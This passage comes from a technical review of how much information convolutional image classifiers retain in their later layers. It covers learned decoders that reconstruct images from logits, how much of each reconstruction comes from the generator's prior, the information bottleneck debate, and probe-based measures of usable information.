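where the sum runs over the training photographs xᵢ. With enough data and a flexible enough decoder, the best solution is

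f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

which is the average of all natural images with the representation Φ₀, weighted by how common they are. To see why, consider one pixel that is black (0) in half of the photographs with a given representation and white (1) in the other half. A decoder that always answers 0, or always answers 1, has an average squared error of 0.5. A decoder that answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25, so training pushes the output towards grey.

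Blur in an average image shows where the representation does not determine the details, while a sharp edge means that nearly all photographs with this representation have an edge there. A weak decoder also produces blur, so Dosovitskiy and Brox checked how much of it came from the decoder. They trained a second set of networks with the same architecture, but let AlexNet's own weights change too and trained only for reconstruction. These networks produced much sharper images from the higher layers. Neither the decoder's design nor the size of the layers had prevented a better picture, so most of the blur with the original AlexNet came from what AlexNet had learned to keep.

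The average images preserved colour and the rough position of objects all the way to the logits. Pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The images from the last two layers were blurry but recognisably similar to the originals. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that late layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect.

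Mahendran and Vedaldi's matched images from the same layers were sharper, but their colours and positions were wrong. The two findings are compatible because the search can return unnatural images whose odd colours don't affect AlexNet's representation, while the decoder has learned which colours go with a representation in real photographs. As with the points off the curve (t, t²), a property can vary freely across the whole preimage and still be nearly fixed among natural images. Wrong colours in a matched image are therefore not evidence that the layer has lost information about colour.

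#### The coloured apple and the unlikely classes

To test directly whether the logits retain colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make a green version and a blue one. They gave the decoder AlexNet's logits for all three images, and it reconstructed each in its own colour. The change of hue also affected the classification, which helps explain why the logits retain colour.

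To find out which of the 1,000 logits carried the information, they reconstructed each picture twice, once from the five largest logits with the others set to zero, and once from the other 995 with the five largest set to zero. Reconstruction quality depended little on the top five and mostly on the classes to which AlexNet assigned low probability. For example, a green tint might slightly raise the scores of many green animals and vegetables without bringing any of them close to the top score. The poor result from five logits alone is somewhat hard to interpret, because the decoder had never trained on lists that were almost all zeros. The test without the top five is more convincing, since removing the network's actual answer did little harm to the reconstruction.

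This also helps explain how so much information about a picture can pass through a layer meant to name its class, since training doesn't force the small logits to be the same for every picture of a beagle.

#### Which units are active

In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every nonzero activation in a layer with the same positive number, chosen to keep the Euclidean norm of the activations unchanged. This hardly affected reconstructions from the sixth layer. Nearly all the information the decoder could use from that layer was therefore in which units were active. That pattern takes at most 4,096 bits to record, far fewer than the raw image.

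Setting a random half of the activations to zero did more damage than discarding all their exact values. But removing the weakest half of the active units made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The networks trained for reconstruction were very sensitive to such changes, so the on-off code seems to come from training for classification with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

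### From one sharp image to many samples

Average images reflect uncertainty but are hard to look at, and pixel error can rank images in ways that people would disagree with. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) gives the example of a pattern of black and white stripes. If a reconstruction shifts the stripes by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong by the full range from black to white. A plain grey rectangle contains no stripes, yet it gets half the error because every pixel is wrong by only half the range.

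The new decoder minimised a weighted sum of three losses. The first was the old pixel error. The second compared the reconstruction with the original in the feature space of a trained network, where small shifts make little difference but changes in edges and textures matter. The third came from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the decoder to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. The decoder lowers this loss by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real, so the discriminator acts as a natural image prior learned from data. The reconstructions became much sharper, and even those from the class probabilities showed texture, colour and position.

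However, this decoder returns only one image for each representation. The image is no longer an average, so it has no blur to show which details could have been different. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi had raised a related concern about learned decoders, that an average may be less useful than samples for showing what a representation leaves open.

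Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained a model of the whole distribution of images that could lie behind a representation. Their model builds the probability of an image x out of one factor per pixel value:

p(x | Φ₀) = p(x₁ | Φ₀) · p(x₂ | x₁, Φ₀) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, Φ₀) · …

Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the real image that produced each representation. To generate an image, the program draws one pixel value at a time, from left to right and top to bottom, choosing each at random from its distribution given the values already drawn. The squared-error decoder is a special case in which every pixel varies independently around its mean by the same amount.

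Nash and colleagues used small classifiers and small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10. For the digits, even the logits retained the style and slant of the handwriting. For CIFAR-10, from the fully connected layer onwards, the samples varied much more but still shared colours, textures and the structure of objects.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier on digits that had been randomly moved, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas. The classifier had a global pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each feature map and discards where it occurred. Samples from the layer after the pooling each showed a crisp digit in the same style and at the same angle as the original, but in a different place, so the layer had lost only the position. Average images from the same layer were nearly featureless smears because they blended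 digits in different positions. On their own, they would wrongly suggest that the layer had lost almost everything.

In *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), Rombach, Esser and Ommer proposed a faster way to draw samples. They first train an autoencoder, which compresses an image x into a list E(x) and can rebuild the image from it. This list contains both what the classifier's representation Φ(x) keeps and what it discards. They then train an invertible network t to turn E(x), given Φ(x), into a list v that looks like Gaussian noise and is independent of Φ(x). Because t is invertible, v must contain whatever Φ(x) leaves out. To draw a sample, they pick random noise v, run t backwards to get t⁻¹(v | Φ₀), and decode the result into an image. Across samples drawn with different noise, what the layer kept stays the same and what it discarded changes.

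They applied this method to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 pictures. The variation between samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, and pose varied more in deeper layers, but glasses remained visible in samples from every layer. FaceNet therefore retains information about whether a person is wearing glasses, which is a weakness in a system that should recognise the same person with or without them.

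### What the logits of a modern classifier give back

By 2021, image generators had improved a great deal, and Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, asked whether earlier reconstructions from logits had looked poor because the logits contained little or because the decoders were weak. They adapted BigGAN, a generator that normally produces a picture from a class label and random noise. In place of the label, they supplied the full list of logits z, which sets the scale and offset of the feature maps throughout the generator. The discriminator computes features Ψ(x) of an image and scores it as

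D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x)

The w₁ term rewards images that look real, and the W₂z term rewards images that fit the logits. No term compares the image's pixels with those of the original.

They trained generators for three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3. All the images were 64 by 64 pixels, so the experiment didn't test fine detail. They also retrained Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 method on the logits of the robust ResNet-152, to compare decoders on the same classifier. Four people then saw pairs of reconstructions next to the original and chose the closer one, for 64 images in each comparison. The table also gives LPIPS, a measure of the distance between the reconstruction and the original (lower is better).

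| Comparison | Share of choices | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder against 2016 decoder, both on the robust ResNet-152 | 87.5% to 12.5% | 0.3138 against 0.3092 |
| Robust against standard ResNet-152, both with the new decoder | 76.5% to 23.5% | 0.3138 against 0.3755 |
| Standard ResNet-152 against Inception-V3, both with the new decoder | 52.7% to 47.3% | 0.3755 against 0.3881 |

In the top row, people overwhelmingly chose the new decoder, but the old one scored slightly better on LPIPS. LPIPS compares images by their features in a trained network, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that such distances agree with human judgements much better than older measures do. But the 2016 decoder was trained with a loss very similar to LPIPS, so Teterwak and colleagues think LPIPS overrates it.

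The bottom row shows no clear preference. With only 256 choices (four people, 64 images each), chance alone would often produce a split of 52.7% to 47.3%. The other two results are far too lopsided to be chance, but they come from only four people.

In general, the reconstructions kept the colours, the textures and the type of background. They often lost:

- whether the picture was mirrored
- the exact positions of objects
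- the details of the background
- the number of objects, such as how many hockey players or dogs were in the picture

Changing the generator's random noise while keeping the logits fixed gave similar results. The samples differed mostly in pose, size and position, and many were mirror images of one another, but none were upside down. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lost information about mirroring and position because their training had included mirrored and shifted copies of the pictures.

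Dosovitskiy and Brox found that AlexNet's logits retained rough position. The difference from ResNet-152 may be partly due to architecture. AlexNet passes its last feature maps to fully connected layers, which can treat each location differently, while ResNet-152 first averages over all locations. Nash and colleagues' experiment with global pooling also supports this explanation.

Reconstructions of misclassified images were about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. If the classifier had mistaken a dog for a cat at an early stage, the reconstruction might have looked like a cat. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the misclassifications come from badly placed boundaries between classes, and that the representation is sound.

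They also found information in the logits that cannot affect the classifier's answer. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions from the robust network. To check this without a decoder, they brightened photographs and measured the logits. The best-fitting shift common to all the logits rose with brightness, so the robust network's logits contain information about brightness in this shift.

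More recent work has replaced the generator with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) reconstructs 256-by-256-pixel images from the 1,000 ImageNet logits and describes each as one sample from the preimage. The older approaches are still in use. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares its method with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and an up-convolutional decoder, and *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains decoders for modern pretrained encoders.

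### How much of the picture comes from the prior

BigGAN can produce a convincing dog from the label "dog" alone. When a decoder reconstructs a realistic dog from logits, the logits may therefore have supplied little beyond the class, with the decoder filling in the rest from its training photographs. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes the general point that a learned decoder's output depends on its architecture and training data as well as on the representation.

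In one of Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 experiments, we know that the prior supplied the detail. Besides AlexNet, they inverted HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in small cells of the picture. They computed HOG from greyscale pictures, so it contained no colour information, but they trained the decoder to output colour images. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. It left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour.

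Knowing the edges reduces uncertainty about the colour, because things shaped like grass are usually green. In that statistical sense, HOG contains some information about colour. But it can't be used to distinguish green grass from grass painted blue, so the decoder would return green for both. To find out whether a detail came from the representation, researchers need pictures in which the prior would get that detail wrong.

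Blue apples are rare in the training photographs, so a decoder relying on the prior would have reconstructed a blue apple as red or green. The decoder reconstructed it as blue, which means that AlexNet's logits carried the colour of this particular picture. The test used only one photograph, in three colours, but it is better evidence about colour than realistic green lawns, which a decoder could produce from the prior alone.

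Teterwak and colleagues tested the prior more broadly by giving their ImageNet classifiers and generators pictures from outside the training data, including CIFAR-100 images, handwritten digits and items of clothing. The robust network's reconstructions were substantially better than the standard network's. Since both generators had learned from the same photographs, the difference must come largely from the logits. They also rotated ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees. The reconstructions preserved textures such as undergrowth fairly well but badly distorted animals, which are almost always upright in ImageNet. Reconstructing animal shapes accurately therefore depends on a familiar orientation, though this test can't separate a failure of the generator from a failure of the classifier.

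Another check is to run the reconstruction through the classifier again. A true member of the preimage would produce the original representation. For images that the classifier had labeled correctly, Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions received the same class 54% of the time with the robust network and 49.3% with the standard one. That is far above chance for 1,000 classes, so the reconstructions contain much of what the classifier responds to. But about half of them receive a different class, so the network doesn't treat them as identical to the originals.

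Nash and colleagues compared representations directly for 500 test pictures from each dataset, with the most similar training picture as a reference. In the fully connected layer of their CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest training picture was closer to the original than the samples were: the average distance was 0.528 for that picture, 0.579 for the best of ten samples and 0.739 for a random sample. In the convolutional layers, even a random sample was closer than the nearest training picture.

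Realism is a poor substitute for such checks. Rombach and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones and is lower for more realistic sets. For AlexNet, the FID rose only from 23.6 at the last convolutional layer to 27.4 at the class probabilities, although much of the picture's detail disappears between those layers. The sampler fills in whatever the representation doesn't specify with plausible content, so its pictures look about equally good at any depth. When the researchers gave a standard ResNet-50 patches of pure texture, samples from its penultimate layer showed complete objects of the matching class, even though the input contained no objects.

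Researchers who reconstruct what people see from recordings of their brain activity have met the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) argues that a realistic appearance was a reasonable sign of an accurate reconstruction when realistic images were hard to produce, but no longer is now that generative models can produce them. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result. *BrainBits* (2024) proposes reporting every result alongside a floor, which is the score the generator reaches through its prior alone, and a ceiling, which is the score it would reach if the decoding were perfect.

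A similar baseline would be useful for classifiers too. Teterwak and colleagues asked people to choose between two reconstructions, but never between a reconstruction and an ordinary BigGAN image of the correct class. Their comparisons show which decoder and which classifier give better reconstructions, but not how much information the logits add beyond the class label.

If a detail changes from sample to sample, such as whether the image is mirrored, the representation doesn't fix it. If the detail stays the same, either the representation or the prior could be responsible, and testing an unusual input can show which. Inferring invariances from variation also requires a sampler that covers all the possibilities. Generators trained with a discriminator may leave some out, and Teterwak and colleagues warn that theirs could miss subtle invariances that the discriminator didn't learn to detect.

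### Many representations for one image

The binarised activations in AlexNet's sixth layer show that a decoder can return nearly the same picture from two very different lists of numbers. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani studied this systematically in *Readout Representation* (October 2025). They computed the representations of 64 ImageNet photographs in VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and added random noise to each representation. They then searched for an image whose representation matched the noisy one.

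They measured distances as one minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect correlation and 1 means none. In the lower layers, they could move a representation by 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. Moving a representation by 0.7 requires adding noise with about ten times its variance.

As a prior, they used an untrained image-generating network whose structure favours natural-looking pictures. Because it is untrained, it can't fill gaps with content learned from other images. It does remove noise, however, so the prior alone might explain the recovery. To check, they added noise directly to the pixels and cleaned the picture up with the same prior. The table gives what they call the representation size, the largest distance at which the picture was still recoverable, with its standard deviation.

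| Where the noise went | Representation size |
|---|---|
| Pixels, with no classifier involved | 0.32 ± 0.047 |
| First group of convolutions | 0.81 ± 0.024 |
| Second group | 0.78 ± 0.046 |
| Third group | 0.73 ± 0.093 |
| Fourth group | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| Fifth group | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

The layers up to the third group tolerate far more noise than the prior alone can explain, probably because their outputs are redundant. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the first convolution of VGG19 outputs about 3.2 million numbers, more than 20 times as many as the picture contains. Most random changes to these numbers give combinations that no picture could produce, and the closest match among real pictures remains the original. Onoo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model in which 100 units with overlapping responses encode a single number. The fifth group of convolutions has much less redundancy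 because it outputs fewer numbers than the picture contains.

Onoo and colleagues propose defining an image's representation as the set of all lists of activations from which a given method can recover the image. Under this definition, an image can have many such lists, and different images can share the same one. The definition depends on the recovery method, and it doesn't require the rest of the network to respond to a noisy list as it would to the original.

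The result holds only for early and middle layers. In the fifth group of convolutions, the representation size falls below the value for raw pixels, and the spread between pictures is larger than the average. Pictures that VGG19 classified correctly had larger sizes than misclassified ones, especially in the later layers, but the comparison used only eight pictures of each kind. AlexNet's sixth layer is deeper still and tolerated the loss of all its exact values. However, that change preserved which units were active, while random noise also alters which units are active.

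## Measuring how much information remains

Reconstructions give an idea of which details survive in a late layer, but they don't measure how much information remains. Since 2015, researchers have tried to use information theory to count the bits of information each layer keeps about its input. This led to a long dispute about whether a network must discard information to classify new pictures well.

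### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With 1,000 equally likely classes, every p(x) is 0.001 and the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one class made up 90% of the pictures and the other 999 shared the rest equally, the entropy would be only about 1.5 bits, because the label would be easy to guess.

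The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone learns T. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

Suppose there are four equally likely photographs: a beagle facing left, a beagle facing right, a bus facing left and a bus facing right. The entropy of the photograph is 2 bits. A representation that is 0 for beagles and 1 for buses leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the photograph, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the representation gives each photograph its own number, the mutual information is 2 bits, whichever four numbers it uses. Most classifiers always compute the same representation for the same picture, so the entropy of the representation given the picture, H(T|X), is zero, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the representation, H(T).

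A 64 by 64 colour image, the size that Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed, takes 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits uncompressed. A list of 1,000 logits at 32 bits each takes 32,000 bits, which is less than a third of the raw image but about 3,200 times the roughly 10 bits needed to specify one of 1,000 classes. The logits therefore have room for much more than the class. However, both totals are upper limits on the information present. A network that always produced one of 1,000 fixed lists of logits would convey at most about 10 bits, and the entropy of real photographs is below 98,304 bits because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

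### Why the exact value is not informative

Suppose that X can be any real number between 0 and 1, and that a layer outputs T = X/1,000. Every decimal digit of X can be read from T, and each carries about 3.3 bits. Because the digits never end, the mutual information between X and T is infinite, even though the layer has made every difference between inputs 1,000 times smaller. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviews a proof that the mutual information is also infinite for networks with continuous inputs and many common activation functions.

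Nash and colleagues point out that the mutual information between digital pictures and a layer is finite, because pixels have a finite number of possible values. But calculating it requires the probability of each picture, which nobody knows. Researchers can instead take a dataset of N pictures and treat each as equally likely. Most networks give N different pictures N different representations, so the mutual information is log₂ N at every layer, before and after training. For 10,000 test pictures it is 13.3 bits, which is determined by the size of the dataset.

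To get a number that changes during training, researchers make the representation coarser. In binning, they divide the range of each activation into intervals and record only which interval each activation falls in. Geiger illustrates the effect with 512 pictures from four equally common classes. If the representations of each class form a separate cluster, the estimates depend on the width of the bins as follows:

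| Width of the bins | Estimated information about the picture | Estimated information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the gaps between pictures | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Wider than a cluster, but narrower than the gaps between clusters | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Wider than the whole set | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The network is the same in all three rows. Multiplying all the activations by a constant has the same effect as changing the width of the bins.

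The alternative is to add random noise to the activations before calculating the information. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², one common estimate is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²) ]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the representations of pictures i and j. If all the representations coincide, every exponential is 1 and the estimate is zero. If they are all far apart compared with σ, only the terms with i = j matter and the estimate is log N. It therefore measures how spread out the representations are, in units of noise that the researcher chose.

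Binned estimates can even violate the data-processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which the estimate of information about the input was higher for the fourth hidden layer than for the third throughout training. The third layer had two units and the fourth had twelve, so the fourth had more combinations of bins for the inputs to fall into.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Tishby and Zaslavsky, who had argued in 2015 that generalisation requires compression, described the ideal layer T as one that minimises

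I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where X is the input, Y is the label and β sets how much information about the label is worth. This trade-off is the information bottleneck. A perfect solution would keep everything that the picture reveals about its label and nothing else.

Two years later, an experiment seemed to show networks reaching this solution by themselves. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to answer a yes-or-no question about 12 binary inputs. With only 4,096 possible inputs, they could run all of them through the networks. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 bins to estimate the information, and tracked the estimates from 50 random starting points.

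The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases. They attributed compression to the randomness of training on small batches. Once the error is low, the updates from different batches mostly point in different directions, so the weights drift randomly among settings that keep the error low. They believed compression largely explained the absence of overfitting, though they said their findings needed checking on larger problems. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

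Saxe, Bansal and colleagues set out their objections in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first published in 2018). They reproduced the compression phase with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the activations into 100 bins, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. On MNIST digits, with a larger network and a noise-based estimate, tanh networks again compressed, but ReLU networks compressed only in the final classification layer.

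They explained the difference with a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and then applies tanh or ReLU. With tanh, the activations stay near zero when w is small and spread over more bins as w increases. When w is very large, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so almost all fall into the two outermost bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. The exact activations still determine the input, because tanh is one-to-one. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the others spread over more bins as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising even though ReLU, unlike tanh, merges inputs.

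Saxe and colleagues also tested whether the randomness of small batches causes compression, as had been proposed. They trained networks on the whole dataset at once, which removes this randomness, and found about as much compression as with small batches. In another experiment, some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task. The hidden layers lost information about these inputs while their total information about the input rose. The loss happened during fitting, with no separate phase afterwards. This supports a more modest version of the original idea, in which a network learns to suppress irrelevant information without compressing its input overall.

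Adding noise to the network itself is one way to make the mutual information finite without an arbitrary choice after training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) did this in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that compression happened when the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, because the noise then made those inputs harder to tell apart. They also showed that the earlier binned estimates had been measuring this clustering. The 2017 experiment had therefore recorded a real change in the network, but clustered representations can remain distinct in an ordinary network without noise. Goldfeld and colleagues also found new evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

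Nash and colleagues reported results closer to the original theory. Their decoder assigns a probability to every possible image X given a representation T, and its average log loss can't be lower than H(X|T). Subtracting this loss from H(X) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between X and T. They applied the method to a ReLU network at five points in its training on MNIST, from the start to 100,000 weight updates. In every layer, the bound rose at first and then fell significantly. The bound was considerably higher for a network they deliberately overfitted by training it on only 100 digits without dropout.

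The comparison involves only two training set-ups, which differ in more than compression, so it can't establish that compression caused the better generalisation. The bound also depends on the decoder. It may fall because the layer holds less information or because the information is harder for the decoder to extract.

The method gives a plausible amount in a case where the lost detail is fairly clear. For the digits scattered over a larger canvas, global pooling lowered the bound by about 4.5 nats, or 6.4 bits. That is enough information to choose among about 86 equally likely positions, and the samples from that network had lost the digits' positions. In the ordinary classifiers, however, the largest drop came between the first two convolutional layers, where the samples still looked very similar to the originals. Nash and colleagues suggest that fine pixel detail may contain more information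 than people expect. The number of bits lost is therefore a poor measure of how much visible content has gone.

In 2020, Geiger compared 20 studies of how these quantities change during training. Five found no compression, and nine had mixed results. Six concluded that compression does not cause generalisation. Geiger argues that results from different estimators aren't comparable, because each estimator measures something different under the same name. He also concludes that the evidence against a causal link is more convincing than the evidence for one.

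Some estimates were plainly wrong. In one study, the last layer of a network appeared to contain about 1 bit of information about the label, although the network classified 96.93% of MNIST digits correctly. With ten equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least about 3 bits.

### Counting in small binary networks

In a binary network, each unit outputs only 0 or 1, so the mutual information is finite and can be estimated without adding bins or noise. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) estimate it by counting how often each pattern of zeros and ones occurs, in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. The estimate is reliable only if there are enough pictures to sample the 2ᴰ possible patterns of a layer with D units. With 10,000 pictures, the limit is about ten units. In much wider layers, almost every picture produces its own pattern, and the estimate again approaches log₂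 N.

By one calculation, reliably estimating the information in eight units that each store 8 bits would take about 10³⁵ samples. This requirement rules out many earlier measurements, as well as direct counting in a modern classifier. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so there are far too many possible patterns even if we record only which units are active.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks within the range where counting works, using four datasets that included MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its highest value. In one network trained on MNIST, it fell to just above log₂ 10, which suggests that the layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern for each digit. These results show that at least some networks do compress their inputs, and they don't depend on a choice of bins.

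The amount of information left in a layer had a much less regular relation to accuracy. The researchers varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and compared the information left in a layer with the network's accuracy on held-out pictures. In 12 of 19 comparisons, networks with more compressed layers were significantly less accurate. In four they were significantly more accurate, and in three there was no significant relation. The 19 comparisons are not independent, since some involve different layers of the same networks, and two of the 12 fall outside the reliable range. Still, the results contradict a general rule that compression helps, since a layer can lose information the task needs as well as irrelevant detail.

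Theorists have also tried to revise the framework. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a new version and notes that ReLU networks generalised well without a compression phase. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) avoids bins by using the pattern Π of active and inactive units up to a given layer. All inputs with the same pattern lie in a region where the network is linear. The information about the label Y in the layer's activations T then splits exactly into three terms:

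I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T)

The first term is the label information in the pattern. The second is what the activations add once the pattern is known, and the third is the part of the pattern's label information that is missing from the activations at that layer. Only the first is easy to estimate, but in large networks nearly every picture has its own pattern, so the estimate approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper's remedy is to merge regions in which the network computes nearly the same linear function. The method measures only information about the label, so it can't show how much other information about the picture remains.

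### A classifier that keeps everything until the last step

i-RevNet, the network whose layers can be run backwards, is a direct counterexample to the claim that hidden layers have to discard information. I(X;T) equals H(X) in every layer before its final step, yet it matched a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Later fully invertible RevNets avoid losing information even in the final step.

This result doesn't show how much ordinary classifiers discard. And because i-RevNet needed far more weights, discarding information may still make classification cheaper.

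An untrained i-RevNet is also invertible, so its layers have exactly the same mutual information with the picture as those of a trained one. Mutual information with the picture therefore doesn't reflect what training changes in the hidden layers, even though only the trained network can classify pictures.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues, who gave the example of the message in cipher, defined a quantity that can detect it. They fix a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that T provides about Y is

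I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(y|t) that any decoder q in the family V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average without access to T. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

A small example shows how usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Let a and b be two independent random bits, and let the label be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The bits determine the label, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the two labels. The best linear classifier gives each label probability 1/2, so the usable information for linear classifiers is zero.

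An added layer with three units can output a, b and h = ReLU(a + b − 1), where h is 1 only when both bits are 1. The weighted sum a + b − 2h then equals the label in all four cases, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to usable information, because a layer can do a computation that the decoders in V can't carry out themselves.

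Usable information about the picture can fall while usable information about the class rises. Training may rearrange a layer's activations so that a linear classifier predicts the class from them more accurately but a decoder reconstructs the pixels less accurately. Nash and colleagues' bound is, up to a constant, the usable information for their family of decoders. Its fall during training may therefore result from such a rearrangement, with little loss of mutual information. This could partly reconcile their result with Saxe and colleagues' findings on ReLU networks, although the two groups also used different networks and estimates.

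### How powerful a probe should be

Probes are the usual way to measure usable information about a property. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, as a classifier's last layer does for each class. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites work by Alain and Bengio in which linear probes predicted the class more accurately from deeper layers of convolutional networks.

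Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some, including Alain and Bengio, favour simple probes, because a powerful probe's success may come from its own computation rather than from the representation. Others, including Pimentel and colleagues, favour the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the representation. In the example with two bits, a linear probe on the input would detect no information about the label, even though the input fully determines it.

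Powerful and linear probes are largely suited to different questions. A more powerful probe gives a better estimate of whether information is present. But given enough power and data, it could read the class from the pixels at least as well as from any later layer, so it can't show what the layers contribute. A linear probe can show that contribution, but its failure isn't evidence that the information is missing. Usable information is defined relative to a family of probes, which makes the choice of probe explicit. Researchers can report how the result changes with the size of the probe, along with controls such as random networks or shuffled labels. None of these measurements shows whether the classifier uses the information.

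### Recovering each layer's own input

Spiridonov and colleagues applied this approach to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with the aim of measuring how much each layer discards. A 3 by 3 convolution with 128 input maps reads a patch of 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 numbers at each position. The researchers took such patches from 48,000 images, passed them through the layer's convolution, normalisation and activation function, and trained a linear decoder to recover the patch from the output at that one position. They scored the decoder on 8,000 patches that it had not been trained on:

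R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch. For linear decoders that treat their errors as Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the patches, so R² is a measure of usable information for these decoders.

In seven networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, the R² of convolutions larger than 1 by 1 fell from about 1.0 at the first to 0.1–0.4 at the last. The exceptions were MobileNetV2, whose R² fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and EfficientNet-B0, whose R² rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at its last such layer.

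Whether a layer had enough outputs for the variation in its input predicted R² better than its depth did. In ResNet-50, 1 by 1 convolutions that increase the number of maps had R² near 1 at every depth. A ratio called effective compression compares the variation in the input with the number of outputs. It is the number of principal components, or independent directions of variation, needed to explain 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of outputs. When effective compression was below 1, R² was close to 1. In four ResNet-50 layers of identical size, effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and R² was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

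#### The effect of training

To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones, while keeping the same input patches. The average difference was small. In ResNet-50, trained weights scored 0.003 lower than random ones. Across 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR images, trained weights scored between 0.103 lower (AlexNet) and 0.039 higher (a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10), and they scored lower in 10 of the 13. Much of the loss therefore comes from the shape of the layer and the patches it receives.

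The small averages combine effects that partly cancel. A weight matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs along directions called singular vectors, by amounts called singular values. Giving random weights the trained singular vectors raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks, but giving them the trained singular values lowered it in all 13. Making each unit active as rarely as in the trained layer also lowered R² in all 13. No single property explained the difference between trained and random weights in every network.

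The comparisons between trained and random weights are more reliable than the scores themselves. The researchers also tried larger decoders on 20 layers. They had decided in advance that widening the decoder from 4 to 16 times the number of outputs should make almost no difference in at least 80% of cases, but this held in only 63%. The scores for layers with a real bottleneck are therefore lower bounds. In 18 of the 20 layers, the larger decoders did not change whether trained or random weights scored higher.

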